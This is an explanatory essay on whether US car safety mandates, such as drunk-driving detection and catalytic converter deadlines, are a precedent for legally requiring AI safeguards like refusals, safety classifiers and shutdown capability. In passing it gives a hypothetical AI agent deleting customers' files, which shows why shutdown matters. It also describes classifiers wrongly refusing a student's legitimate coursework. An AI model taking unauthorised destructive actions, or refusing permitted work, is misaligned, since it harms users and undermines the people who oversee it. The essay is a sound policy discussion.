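# Mandated safety technology in cars as a precedent for AI safeguard requirements

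## What the car mandates require and what counts as an AI safeguard

Governments sometimes require manufacturers to build a safety feature into a product before anyone has made the feature work well. Cars supply some of the best-documented cases, because the United States has written binding safety rules for them since the 1960s. Lawmakers now want to require safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI), and the existing safeguards still make mistakes. Both fields raise the questions of how a regulator can require something that does not yet work reliably and what a company must do to comply.

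Most new American cars of the 1974 model year came with a seat belt interlock, a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement before 1974 was out. The alcohol ignition interlock is a breath tester that courts and state agencies usually order for people convicted of drunk driving. It blocks the engine when the driver's reading exceeds 20 milligrams of alcohol per decilitre, a quarter of the usual US limit, according to *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* (2026), a paper on a newer kind of sensor. The device works, but the driver has to blow into it. In November 2021 Congress ordered that every new passenger vehicle detect an impaired driver by itself and act on what it finds. No carmaker sold such a system at the time, and by the regulator's account none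 did in February 2026 either.

### How a vehicle standard becomes binding

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the US Department of Transportation, writes the Federal motor vehicle safety standards, which every new vehicle on sale in the country must meet. A standard normally starts as a published proposal, goes through public comment and ends as a final rule. When NHTSA does not yet know enough to propose a standard, it can publish an advance notice first and ask questions. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale, but it tests some vehicles afterwards.

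Many of these rules are performance standards, which set the result a product must achieve in a stated test and leave the design to the maker. For example, the standard for automatic emergency braking requires that the brakes come on by themselves at speeds up to 90 miles per hour, and that the car avoid hitting other vehicles and pedestrians in a series of test scenarios, according to NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

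The braking standard is also technology-forcing, meaning that it sets a requirement existing products cannot yet meet, so that makers must develop the means. Almost every new light vehicle already has some form of automatic braking. In preliminary tests, though, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light, and NHTSA now wants to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". (The headline on the press release has the mandate already extended. What NHTSA published is a proposal, open to comment for 60 days.)

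The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act) determines what NHTSA may require. Under the U.S. Code, each standard must be practicable, meet a need for motor vehicle safety and be "stated in objective terms". Standards need to be objective because manufacturers certify their own cars. A company must know for certain whether a car it certifies would pass NHTSA's own test, as the agency told Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026).

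For an unfinished technology, the requirement that a standard be "practicable" is the harder one to meet. In its advance notice for the drunk-driving mandate, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), NHTSA says practicability depends on whether the technology can do the job, whether the cost would be prohibitive for the industry, and whether drivers will accept the result. On the first point, a federal appeals court has advised against setting standards when engineers have found many technical problems and agree on no solution. But NHTSA also holds that the technology need not be developed, tested and ready when the standard is issued. The law therefore lets a regulator set a standard before the technology is finished, provided it can show a believable way to finish it.

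Driver acceptance has legal weight. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington remarked that one could hardly call a system practicable if it annoyed motorists so much that they deactivated it. The Safety Act bars manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair shops from knowingly disabling a required safety device, but it does not stop owners from disabling one in their own cars.

### The 2021 mandate, clause by clause

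The mandate for technology that detects impaired drivers is Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021. The section is also known as the HALT Act, after its short title, the Honoring the Abbas Family Legacy to Terminate Drunk Driving Act. Congress opened the section by citing the 10,142 people who died in 2019 in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more. It also cited an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, that detection technology could prevent more than 9,400 such deaths a year.

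A system can qualify under the definition in two ways, which a carmaker may combine. It can "passively monitor the performance of a driver" and accurately identify whether that driver "may be impaired", or it can passively and accurately detect whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the federal benchmark of 0.08. NHTSA calls blood alcohol an imperfect guide to impairment because some regular drinkers develop tolerance or learn to drive more cautiously, while other people drive badly after drinking less. In 2020, 2,041 people died in alcohol-related crashes in which a driver had a blood alcohol concentration between 0.01 and 0.07. Monitoring driver performance covers more kinds of impairment, since NHTSA reads the term to include drowsiness and distraction. The agency left drugs out of the advance notice because the technology and the tests are too immature. It believes a final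 rule could require either kind of detection or both, and need not leave the choice to carmakers.

Congress did not define "passively". NHTSA takes it to mean that the system works without any direct action by the people in the car, which excludes a breathalyser tube and even a deliberate puff towards a sensor in the dashboard. Without the word "passively", the alcohol ignition interlock, which has been on the market for decades, would come close to satisfying the law.

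The law does not put a number on "accurately", and NHTSA has not decided how accurate a detector must be. A detector can wrongly stop a safe driver (a false positive) or wrongly let a dangerous one drive (a false negative). The agency has warned that even a detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time could make millions of errors a year. It says the problem is "around the legal limit", but drivers well above the limit cause most of the harm. Congress noted that 68 per cent of the fatal crashes it was counting involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.15 or higher, nearly double the threshold it wrote into the law.

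The system must also "prevent or limit" the vehicle's operation. What a system does after it detects a problem is its countermeasure. NHTSA's July 2023 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, lists warnings by sight, sound or vibration, a forced reduction in speed, a stop in the lane or on the shoulder, and an interlock on the ignition or the transmission. A warning alone hardly seems to "limit" anything, though the agency is studying warnings too. The risk of a countermeasure depends on its timing as well as its severity. Keeping a parked car parked is fairly safe, but if the system detects alcohol only once the car is moving, stopping in the lane could get the occupants hit from behind or leave a drunk person stranded somewhere unfamiliar. The drafting is also slightly inconsistent, because the system must detect a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 but act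 on one "above the legal limit", which is 0.05 in Utah.

The dates come next, and people misreport them constantly.

| Date | What Section 24220 sets | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2024 | Final rule due; failing that, a first report to Congress | No rule; NHTSA reported on 13 December 2024 |
| At least yearly after that | Another report, until the rule is out | The next report came in February 2026 |
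| 15 November 2027 | Latest date for the rule, with the full extension | Still ahead |
| Two to three years after the rule | New vehicles must comply | November 2029 to November 2030, if the rule comes on the last permitted day |
| 15 November 2031 | If there is still no rule, a report on the barriers, with recommendations | Still ahead |

Every duty in that table except compliance falls on the Secretary of Transportation, who acts through NHTSA. Carmakers have no duties until a final rule exists. The Secretary can extend the deadline by up to three years only after determining that a standard could not yet meet the Safety Act's criteria. NHTSA goes further and reads the section to require a rule only if the rule would meet those criteria. The mandate is therefore weaker as a technology-forcing measure than it looks. Congress set an outer limit of 2027 but also provided for the case where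 no final rule existed by 2031. Unless someone sues, an agency that misses the date mainly has to write more reports. Safety advocates recognized this weakness early. In Roll Call's *Infrastructure law has a mandate for tech to stop drunk drivers* (2021), Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety spoke of "many roadblocks" and called passage by Congress "only the first step".

The table also shows that cars will not have to carry a "kill switch" from 2027, contrary to a common claim on social media. Jalopnik's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) correctly traces the year to the three-year extension, but then calls 2027 the "final implementation date", as if it applied to cars. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* correctly gives November 2027 as the deadline for the standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Driver Impairment and Privacy*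 had earlier forecast that all new cars would have the systems from November 2026. That would have been correct if the rule had been issued on time in 2024 with two years' grace, but it was never issued. European rules add to the confusion because new cars there have had to carry driver monitoring since July 2026. Jalopnik explains that this monitoring targets distraction and warns the driver without slowing or stopping the car.

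### The rulemaking to date

NHTSA issued a request for information about the technology in November 2020, a year before the mandate, and received 12 comments. Its advance notice of 5 January 2024 drew far more. In December 2024, NHTSA reported more than 18,000 comments in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, but by February 2026 it was counting more than 3,000 "unique" ones. The difference is presumably form letters and duplicates.

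In its advance notice, NHTSA described three options (blood alcohol detection, driver monitoring, or a combination) and asked the public for the information it would need to write a proposal. The November 2024 deadline passed ten months later without a proposal. The following September, Representative Debbie Dingell and Senator Ben Ray Luján reminded the agency's head in their *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act* (2025) that he had promised at his Senate confirmation hearing to make the rule a priority.

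In its February 2026 report, NHTSA told Congress that no technology in production vehicles can passively measure a breath or blood alcohol concentration at or above 0.08, and that current systems have yet to show the precision, speed and reliability that the mandate or the Safety Act would require. It said its findings had not changed materially since December 2024. The section on the anticipated timeline gives no date but lists ongoing work on technology readiness, test procedures, consumer acceptance, cybersecurity and privacy. One test project is a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath.

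Representative Chip Roy of Texas filed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026) in April to repeal the section. News coverage from October to early December 2026 shows no new step by NHTSA on impaired driving, and the braking delay of 24 November concerns a separate standard. To meet the 2027 date, the agency would have to publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule in less than a year.

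### Measuring alcohol, or watching the driver

NHTSA sorts detection methods into direct ones, which measure alcohol in the body, and indirect ones, which infer the driver's state from behaviour. These categories correspond roughly to the two definitions in the statute.

Breath sensing is the most mature direct method. In a progress report, NHTSA (2024) described infrared sensors that measure both the alcohol and the carbon dioxide in exhaled air. The carbon dioxide is there to solve a problem of dilution. By the time a driver's breath drifts to a sensor in the dashboard it has mixed with cabin air, so the raw alcohol reading is far too low. But exhaled breath contains a known concentration of carbon dioxide, so the sensor can work out how much the breath has thinned. Leaving aside the little carbon dioxide already in the cabin, the correction is:

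estimated breath alcohol = measured alcohol × (carbon dioxide in undiluted breath ÷ carbon dioxide measured)

If the sensor finds a tenth of the expected carbon dioxide, the system multiplies its alcohol reading by ten. This also multiplies any error in the reading by ten, which probably helps explain why passive sensing is so much harder than measuring a puff of breath at close range.

The puff version already exists. Government Technology, a trade magazine, describes a steering-column sensor that needs only a weak breath in its direction, and a passive one that samples the air around the driver and finishes in the time it takes to get in and fasten the belt. Directed breath suits company and government fleets, which NHTSA notes typically hold their drivers to an alcohol limit close to zero, often 0.02, so the sensor only has to detect that alcohol is present. Distinguishing 0.07 from 0.08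 without the driver's help requires much more precision.

The other direct method, tissue spectroscopy, works by touch. The driver puts a finger on an optical module, which shines light into the skin and measures the light that returns. Alcohol in the capillaries absorbs particular wavelengths, and the system estimates blood alcohol concentration from how much of that light is missing.

Indirect sensing starts from equipment that many cars already have. Cameras track the driver's gaze and eyelids, mostly to catch drowsiness or inattention, and the car measures how much it weaves within its lane. A system could combine these signs to judge whether the driver is drunk. It is difficult to tell a drunk driver from a tired one, and the two need different responses, since an alarm may bring a drowsy driver's attention back but will not sober anyone up. NHTSA's December 2024 report described a review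 of 331 technologies that found no commercially available product that could estimate alcohol or identify alcohol impairment during driving. However, according to Consumer Reports, a few makers of camera systems say that theirs can already detect intoxication and that several models from Japanese manufacturers will include the feature.

Most of the US work on direct sensing has gone through one programme, the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS). NHTSA set it up in 2008 with the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit through which carmakers contribute money. DADSS develops a reference design that manufacturers and parts suppliers can license. By the end of September 2022 it had spent $70.2 million, including $14.9 million, about a fifth, from the private sector.

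The DADSS programme's target dates have slipped by about a year every year. In July 2023 NHTSA expected the specification for a breath sensor that could measure alcohol levels above 0.08 in mass-produced cars to be ready by 2024. In December 2024 the target was the end of 2025. The programme's 2026 statement says the passive sensor will be complete at the end of 2026 and licensing will start in early 2027. It also cites an outside assessment by a large, unnamed parts supplier, which found a credible path to production and no supply problems. NHTSA allowed 18 to 24 months for building a licensed sensor into vehicles, which would put cars with the sensor on sale between the second half of 2028 and early 2029. If NHTSA issued the rule in November 2027, carmakers would have to comply in November 2029 at the earliest, so the programme could slip by most of another year and still be in time. That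 assumes the sensor proves as accurate in ordinary cars as the eventual rule requires.

### Three kinds of AI safeguard

An AI safeguard is a measure built into an AI system, or into the service that delivers it, to prevent harmful use or behaviour. The relevant safeguards vary widely, as breath sensors and brakes do in cars.

Trained refusal is a tendency of the AI model itself. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. The refusals come from the same billions of numerical settings that produce the model's other behaviour, so nobody can remove the safeguard and test it separately, as an engineer could with an alcohol sensor.

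A safety classifier is a smaller automated system, separate from the AI model, that screens requests to the model or the model's answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. If a user asks how to grow a lethal bacterium in bulk, for example, the classifier scores the request. If the score crosses a threshold set by the developer, the service withholds the answer or passes the question to a less capable model. Of the AI safeguards, this is the most similar to the technology required by the 2021 mandate, because it monitors without any deliberate act by the user, compares what it detects with a limit and then applies a countermeasure. Both can also block legitimate use or miss real danger. A microbiology student who cannot get help with coursework is a false positive, like a sober driver whose car will not move. Raising the threshold would reduce such refusals but let more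 disguised requests through.

Shutdown capability is the maintained technical ability to slow, suspend or stop an AI system. For example, a company's staff might find that its AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, is deleting customers' files. If the company has maintained its shutdown capability, engineers can revoke the agent's access and halt every running copy at once. This matches only the "prevent or limit" half of the car mandate, because people, rather than an automatic detector, decide when to use it. To maintain the capability, somebody has to know where all the copies run, have the authority to stop them and have rehearsed doing it. The capability covers only computers the developer controls, so a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot switch off the copies that other people run on their own machines.

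## The case for requiring a safeguard before it is ready

Supporters of the 2021 mandate think passive alcohol detection is still unfinished largely because no carmaker has had a commercial reason to finish it. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), argued in *The ultimate solution to impaired driving is in reach* (2023) that carmakers have little incentive to sell such a system because few buyers would pay extra for it. He thinks a legal requirement would "push it over the finish line".

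Survey answers fit this account. IIHS's *Alcohol-detection systems could prevent more than a fourth of U.S. road fatalities* (2020) cites a 2009 poll in which nearly two-thirds of American drivers supported putting detectors in all vehicles, as long as they were fast, accurate and unobtrusive. Fewer than half said they would pay extra for one, even at under $500. These answers are consistent because a detector in a buyer's own car mainly restrains the buyer, while protection from drunk drivers depends on detectors in other people's cars, which no individual can buy.

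Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a victims' organisation, led the campaign for the law. Its head of government affairs, Stephanie Manning, told Streetsblog USA in *Feds' Proposed Impaired Driving Rule is a Bigger Deal Than You Think* that "people drive drunk because they can." She concedes that a new standard takes decades to reach every car on the road, but thinks this may still be quicker than rebuilding the roads. Opponents can cite the sensor programme's missed target dates as proof that the technology is immature, while supporters can attribute the delays to the lack of a law requiring anyone to finish the project.

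In their September 2025 letter, Dingell and Luján applied the same reasoning to the regulator. They complained that NHTSA's first report to Congress lacked the timeline the law required, and asked for one covering the proposal, the comment period and the final rule.

Carmakers do sometimes invest in safety technology without a deadline. IIHS began rating seat belt reminders in 2022, and the share of models with a good rating rose from 16 per cent in 2022 to nearly three-quarters of 2025 models, according to IIHS (2025). IIHS now plans to add impairment detection to the criteria for its top safety award. But a more persistent belt chime was easy to build. A rating can speed the spread of a feature that already works, but it is less clear that it would lead carmakers to finish developing technology that does not work yet.

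### What the lives-saved estimate assumes

According to the letter, alcohol-impaired driving crashes killed 12,429 people in 2023, or 34 a day, and drunk driving accounted for 30 per cent of all traffic deaths over the past decade. Supporters compare this toll with the IIHS estimate that Congress cited in the mandate.

Farmer (2021), in *Potential lives saved by in-vehicle alcohol detection systems*, started from US fatal crashes between 2015 and 2018 and grouped them by the highest blood alcohol concentration among the drivers involved and by that driver's age. Some of those crashes would have happened anyway, so Farmer counted only the share due to alcohol:

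share of deaths avoided = 1 − 1 ÷ relative risk

Relative risk is how many times more likely a driver at a given alcohol level is to die in a crash than a sober driver of the same age. At 0.09 it is 60 for drivers aged 16 to 21 and 16 for those aged 35 or over, so by the formula alcohol accounts for about 98 per cent of deaths in the younger group and 94 per cent in the older. Adding up the groups gave an estimated 37,636 avoidable deaths over the four years if no driver had reached 0.08. That is 9,409 a year, about a quarter of all road deaths. If no driver had drunk anything, the estimate was about 12,000 a year.

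Those totals describe a country in which every car has the device. Farmer also estimated slower and narrower introductions:

| Who gets the system | Lives saved a year if it blocks drivers at 0.08 or above | If it blocks any alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| All new cars, 3 years after a mandate | about 1,000 | about 1,300 |
| All new cars, 6 years after | about 2,000 | about 2,600 |
| All new cars, 12 years after | about 4,600 | about 5,900 |
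| Every car on the road | 9,409 | about 12,000 |
| Only drivers with a recent drunk-driving conviction | 837 | 986 |
| Only fleet vehicles | 348 | 465 |

Farmer's figures are best treated as upper limits, because he assumes that the detector never misses a drunk driver and that nobody disables it or borrows an older car. He also attributes the whole difference in risk to alcohol, although people who drive drunk may well take more risks when sober too. IIHS now gives a figure of more than 10,000 lives a year, presumably because deaths have risen since 2018.

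Even if detectors in new cars worked only half as well as Farmer assumed, they would still save about 2,300 lives a year after 12 years, nearly three times the most that fitting them only to convicted drivers' cars could achieve. Doing nothing is also expensive. Dingell and Luján put the economic toll at more than $68.9 billion a year. Zuby cites NHTSA's calculation that illegal impaired driving cost society $296 billion in 2019, which presumably also includes a money value for lost life and health. NHTSA will have to weigh such a figure against the price of equipping every new car.

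### How a deadline produced the catalytic converter

All this shows that a working detector would be worth having, but not that a law can bring one into existence. The best evidence that laws can produce new safeguards comes from car exhaust controls. According to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), car industry researchers concluded in 1957 that catalytic converters were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) from exhaust. A converter passes the exhaust over a catalyst, typically a platinum-group metal, which helps turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. The researchers warned readers not to expect converters on cars soon.

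California made the first push with a 1963 law that required exhaust controls on new cars one year after the state certified that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not install any before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from outside firms. In August the carmakers announced that they could meet the 1966 model year after all, with devices of their own, none of them converters.

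In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the parties settled. That year Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, presented a paper called "We've done the job—What's Next?" to fellow engineers. According to Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016), Heinen estimated that cutting emissions further would cost $10 billion and doubted that exhaust was much of a health problem.

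On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90 per cent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 rules allowed. A matching cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the 1975 limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles. A car with no controls emitted about 8.7 and 87 grams per mile respectively.

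The Act offered carmakers only one form of relief, a single one-year suspension. To grant it, the EPA had to find that the delay was essential to the public interest, that the company had made "all good faith efforts", and that effective technology was not available. The EPA also could not grant the suspension if a National Academy of Sciences study had indicated that the technology was available.

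Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. They had a case. Of some 500 test cars, one had met the limits and none had done so over 50,000 miles. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, turned them all down in May on the strength of a prediction:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The EPA calculated a hydrocarbon deterioration factor of 0.80 for Ford's cars, whereas the Academy had used 2.5. A factor of 0.80 implies that the cars would get cleaner with age.

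Ford, Chrysler, General Motors and International Harvester sued, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, decided in February 1973, Judge Leventhal sent the EPA's decision back. He rejected the carmakers' argument that "available" meant already in existence when they applied. He held that a regulator could count on progress during the two years before production, but had to show that its method of prediction was reliable, which the EPA had not done.

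Leventhal also compared the harm from a needless one-year delay with the harm from wrongly refusing one. A needless delay would do little harm to air quality, because the 1974 rules already cut hydrocarbons by 80 per cent and carbon monoxide by 69 per cent from uncontrolled levels. Wrongly refusing the delay could leave the industry with cars it could not legally sell. If the EPA then relaxed the standard at the last minute, Ford would suffer most, because it had gone furthest with the best converter and would be left with cars that performed worse than its rivals'.

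The technology had improved by April 1973, when Ruckelshaus ruled again. The ruling, in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), records that six General Motors cars had finished the 50,000-mile test. Three met the 1975 limits and two came close. The new controls were expected to cost about $160 more per car than the 1973 controls. Every carmaker nevertheless said the technology was not available. The EPA's new analysis found that General Motors could meet the standard on at least 93 per cent of its sales, Ford on 55 per cent, American Motors and International Harvester on 26 per cent each, and Chrysler on none.

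Ruckelshaus granted the year but attached conditions. Cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, had to meet limits strict enough to require converters in 1975. The rest of the country got looser interim limits, which still halved emissions from the 1974 level. He worried mainly that the industry was about to make more than ten million units of a part it had never mass-produced, and that a failure could stop production. He said he might have discounted this warning if only carmakers had given it, but a converter-parts manufacturer gave it too, against its own financial interest.

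Converters went on most new American cars in the 1975 model year, but the full 90 per cent cuts took longer. Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. The EPA also concluded that the sulphuric acid mist from converter-equipped cars was a potentially serious health hazard, according to a 1975 presidential statement in the Ford Library.

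The carmakers were therefore right that they could not meet the original limits across the whole 1975 fleet, but the technology was closer than they claimed. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called the three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides, "a theoretical possibility". In 1976 a Volvo fitted with one met the original 1976 limits.

### Whether the 2021 mandate has the same advantages

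In 1970, Congress set carmakers a numerical target for cutting emissions. Emissions were measured in grams per mile on a fixed test cycle, which left little room for argument about whether a car had passed. The 2021 mandate for technology to prevent drunk driving also contains a number, a blood alcohol limit of 0.08%, and a laboratory can check a breath sensor against it. But the mandate sets no required accuracy, and it also allows systems that monitor how someone drives, for which there is no agreed unit of measurement.

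Engineers in 1970 also knew which chemical reactions they needed. Firms already sold catalysts for other uses, such as mining machinery, but engineers still had to make them survive in a car. The catalysts needed unleaded petrol, because lead coats them and stops them working, and the EPA ordered fuel companies to supply it. Alcohol sensing is comparable, at least for breath, because engineers know the method but still have to make it accurate without the driver's help. It would be unfair to count this unfinished work heavily against the 2021 mandate, since no car had passed the 50,000-mile test when Congress set the 1975 standard either.

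Evidence from a supplier and a rival weakened the carmakers' claim that they could not meet the 1975 emissions limits. Engelhard, which made catalysts, told the EPA in 1972 that its converter had met the limits for 25,000 miles. Honda's new engine met them without a converter, and every Honda that the EPA tested passed easily. Ruckelshaus expected buyers to move to whichever company could comply, so slower firms had reason to fear losing sales. In alcohol sensing, carmakers help fund the leading project, DADSS, so its developers are less independent than Engelhard was. Firms that say their driver-facing cameras can already recognise drunkenness could provide the kind of outside evidence that Engelhard did, if they can prove their claim.

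The largest difference is who must act. The 1970 Act itself set the standard, and a car that failed it could not be sold. The threat was partly a bluff, since Leventhal thought the EPA would "undoubtedly" never shut down an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. But the companies could get only a one-year extension without going back to Congress, and they had to show that they had tried to meet the standard. When Engelhard testified that Chrysler had refused its catalysts partly because of Engelhard's outspoken evidence the year before, the EPA subpoenaed six volumes of Chrysler's documents and found that Chrysler had been spending about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as General Motors and Ford.

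The 2021 mandate, by contrast, so far binds only the regulator, NHTSA, which can postpone the standard by its own finding. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the way a regulator carries out such a rule strongly affects what an industry develops. In the early 1970s, the EPA set carmakers technology-forcing deadlines for emissions and NHTSA did so for crash protection such as airbags. The emission rules went better. According to Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave's explanation is that the EPA had to rely on Congress for delays, whereas NHTSA could move its own dates and so was easier to fight. Lee and colleagues think this leaves out how hard each technology was to develop. That is a fair objection, but it does not help the 2021 mandate much, because the mandate combines a difficult technology with the weaker form of deadline. Catalytic converters reached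 showrooms less than four years after Congress acted, while NHTSA has not proposed a standard five years after the 2021 law.

A failed converter was also harmless to the driver. Ruckelshaus noted that it would sit inert on the tailpipe while the car ran as before, so requiring converters early risked money and some clean air. A failed alcohol detector can keep a sober person from driving home, a risk the exhaust precedent doesn't cover.

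### The same argument for AI

Customers can easily see whether an AI model writes good code, but it is much harder for them to see how it would respond to a request for help with a nerve agent. Most of the people that response could hurt are not customers. AI developers therefore seem to have the same weak incentive as carmakers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a related problem using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do.

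Their model has a regulator and two firms. The generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both. The firms agree how to split the revenue, then the generalist brings the technology to safety level *b*₀, and the specialist raises it to *b*₁. In the simplest version, revenue is *r* × *b*₁. The generalist pays *c*₀*b*₀² and the specialist pays *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)², so each further step in safety costs more than the last. Either firm can refuse to take part if it would lose money.

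Setting *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ to 1 and splitting revenue equally gives these results:

| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule that binds only the specialist, and requires slightly less safety than the firms were already delivering, makes the product less safe. The generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must now reach 0.49 alone and will still just about break even. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and prove that for every revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. The drop in safety is tiny in this example, but it grows with the generalist's share of revenue.

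When the rule is set higher and binds both firms, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more. The firms could not have reached this result by agreement, because once the generalist has brought the technology to 0.5, the specialist profits most by adding 0.25 and stopping, whatever it promised beforehand. The generalist foresees this and invests less. A legal minimum makes the promise binding, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games in a fuller version of the model, with performance as a second quality, and found the same two patterns. Regulation helped both firms when it fell roughly equally on them.

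This implies that lawmakers should place a safety duty on the company that trains the model as well as on the businesses that build products on it. The original developer does most of the work of training a model to refuse harmful requests, while a hospital software firm, for example, can do little more than add a classifier.

But the model assumes that a safer product earns more, whereas the advocates' argument starts from Zuby's complaint that it does not. If buyers pay nothing extra for safety, and safety work does not make performance cheaper, a minimum standard only adds to both firms' costs. It may still be worth imposing for the sake of everyone else, but the firms no longer gain from it.

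The model also assumes that both firms know how to buy more safety and at what price, and that the regulator can measure it and punish any shortfall. It therefore leaves out the uncertainty that makes an unfinished safeguard hard to regulate. People harmed by the product are not players in the game, and blocking a legitimate user carries no penalty. There is only one generalist, so no competitor can show that a stricter standard is achievable, as Engelhard and Honda did. The safety levels also do not correspond to anything a regulator can measure today, so a legislator cannot use them to tell whether a particular bill is strong enough to help or weak enough to backfire.

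## The case for waiting until a safeguard is proven

American carmakers' main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), agreed in its comment on NHTSA's advance notice that a working alcohol detector would save lives. Because drunk driving kills so many people, the group expects the official cost-benefit analysis to strongly favor a mandate, and it asks NHTSA not to take that as permission to write expensive requirements. It objects to the timing because a detector that can stop a car has to be fast and almost never wrong, in all conditions and for the life of the vehicle, and it says such sensors "do not currently exist".

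### What carmakers fear from an early rule

A premature rule would harm sober drivers first. Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting head, pointed out in December 2023 that a driver wrongly stopped might be trying to reach a hospital, according to Autoblog's *NHTSA's proposal to require anti-drunk-driving tech is up for public comment* (2023). The Alliance assumed 1.1 billion trips a day and calculated that one wrong result in every 10,000 trips would stop about 110,000 sober drivers daily. NHTSA counts 227 billion driving trips a year, which would lower the figure to about 62,000.

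A drunk driver could misuse an override meant for emergencies, because the car cannot verify that an emergency is real. The Alliance worries that a manufacturer could be liable for letting that person drive, and it wants NHTSA to specify in the standard when drivers may use an override, if ever.

Intervening in a moving car is even harder. The Alliance notes that NHTSA's own investigators might treat a car that stops itself in a traffic lane as defective, which can lead to a recall. Pulling over to the shoulder would be safer, but the Alliance says only a car that can drive itself with no human standing by could do that, so a rule requiring it would in effect require self-driving cars.

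The Alliance also fears that a bad first version would turn the public against later ones. It cites the backlash against the seat belt interlock of the 1970s and predicts that persistent false alarms would reduce trust even in a system that only gives warnings. Because research found that loud, persistent seat belt reminders worked about as well as a lockout, the Alliance suggests that NHTSA study whether warnings might also be enough for impaired drivers. The comparison probably fails for drunk drivers because a warning does not make them sober, as the Alliance concedes in the same comment.

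The Alliance's last worry, which some academics share, is that a rule can lock in an immature design. *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, gives two examples. NHTSA first asked for views on electric vehicle safety in 1991, proposed a standard in 1998, issued it in 2010 and was still amending it years later. Carmakers in Europe have been able to replace door mirrors with cameras and screens since 2016, but in 2022 American buyers still could not have these systems because the US standard required mirrors.

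A performance standard for alcohol detectors should do less of this damage, because it would leave the choice of sensor open. It could still do some if NHTSA set the required accuracy at the level sensors can reach in 2027, because makers would then have little reason to go further. The Alliance would prefer a requirement that tightens in stages. It said that starting with drivers at 0.15 or above, an idea NHTSA had raised in its notice, "may be good public policy", since sensors should wrongly stop fewer people at that level and would still catch the drivers who do most of the harm. It added that no sensor was mature enough even for this.

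The GW commentary relies on recalls to protect the public in the meantime, because NHTSA can act against an unsafe car before anyone gets hurt. Recalls work for a new feature that turns out to be dangerous, but not for a missing safety feature, since a car without an alcohol detector is not defective.

In its February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA cites "industry experts" for the judgement that no detection technology is reliable enough to support a requirement. The wording closely follows the Alliance's comment from nearly two years earlier, which introduced that judgement by agreeing with NHTSA's own review of the technology. The regulator and the industry are therefore partly citing each other. Both may well be right, as nobody has shown a production car with detection that reliable, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be.

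### How NHTSA stopped forcing technology

NHTSA was once much bolder. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, describes an early phase that ended in 1974. In those years the agency mostly wrote standards, some of which required safety features that carmakers had no plans to develop. Carmakers could challenge a standard in court as soon as NHTSA issued it, before it applied to any car. NHTSA lost some important cases this way, including *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), where the deciding issue was a crash-test dummy, and Mashaw and Harfst call the losses "devastating".

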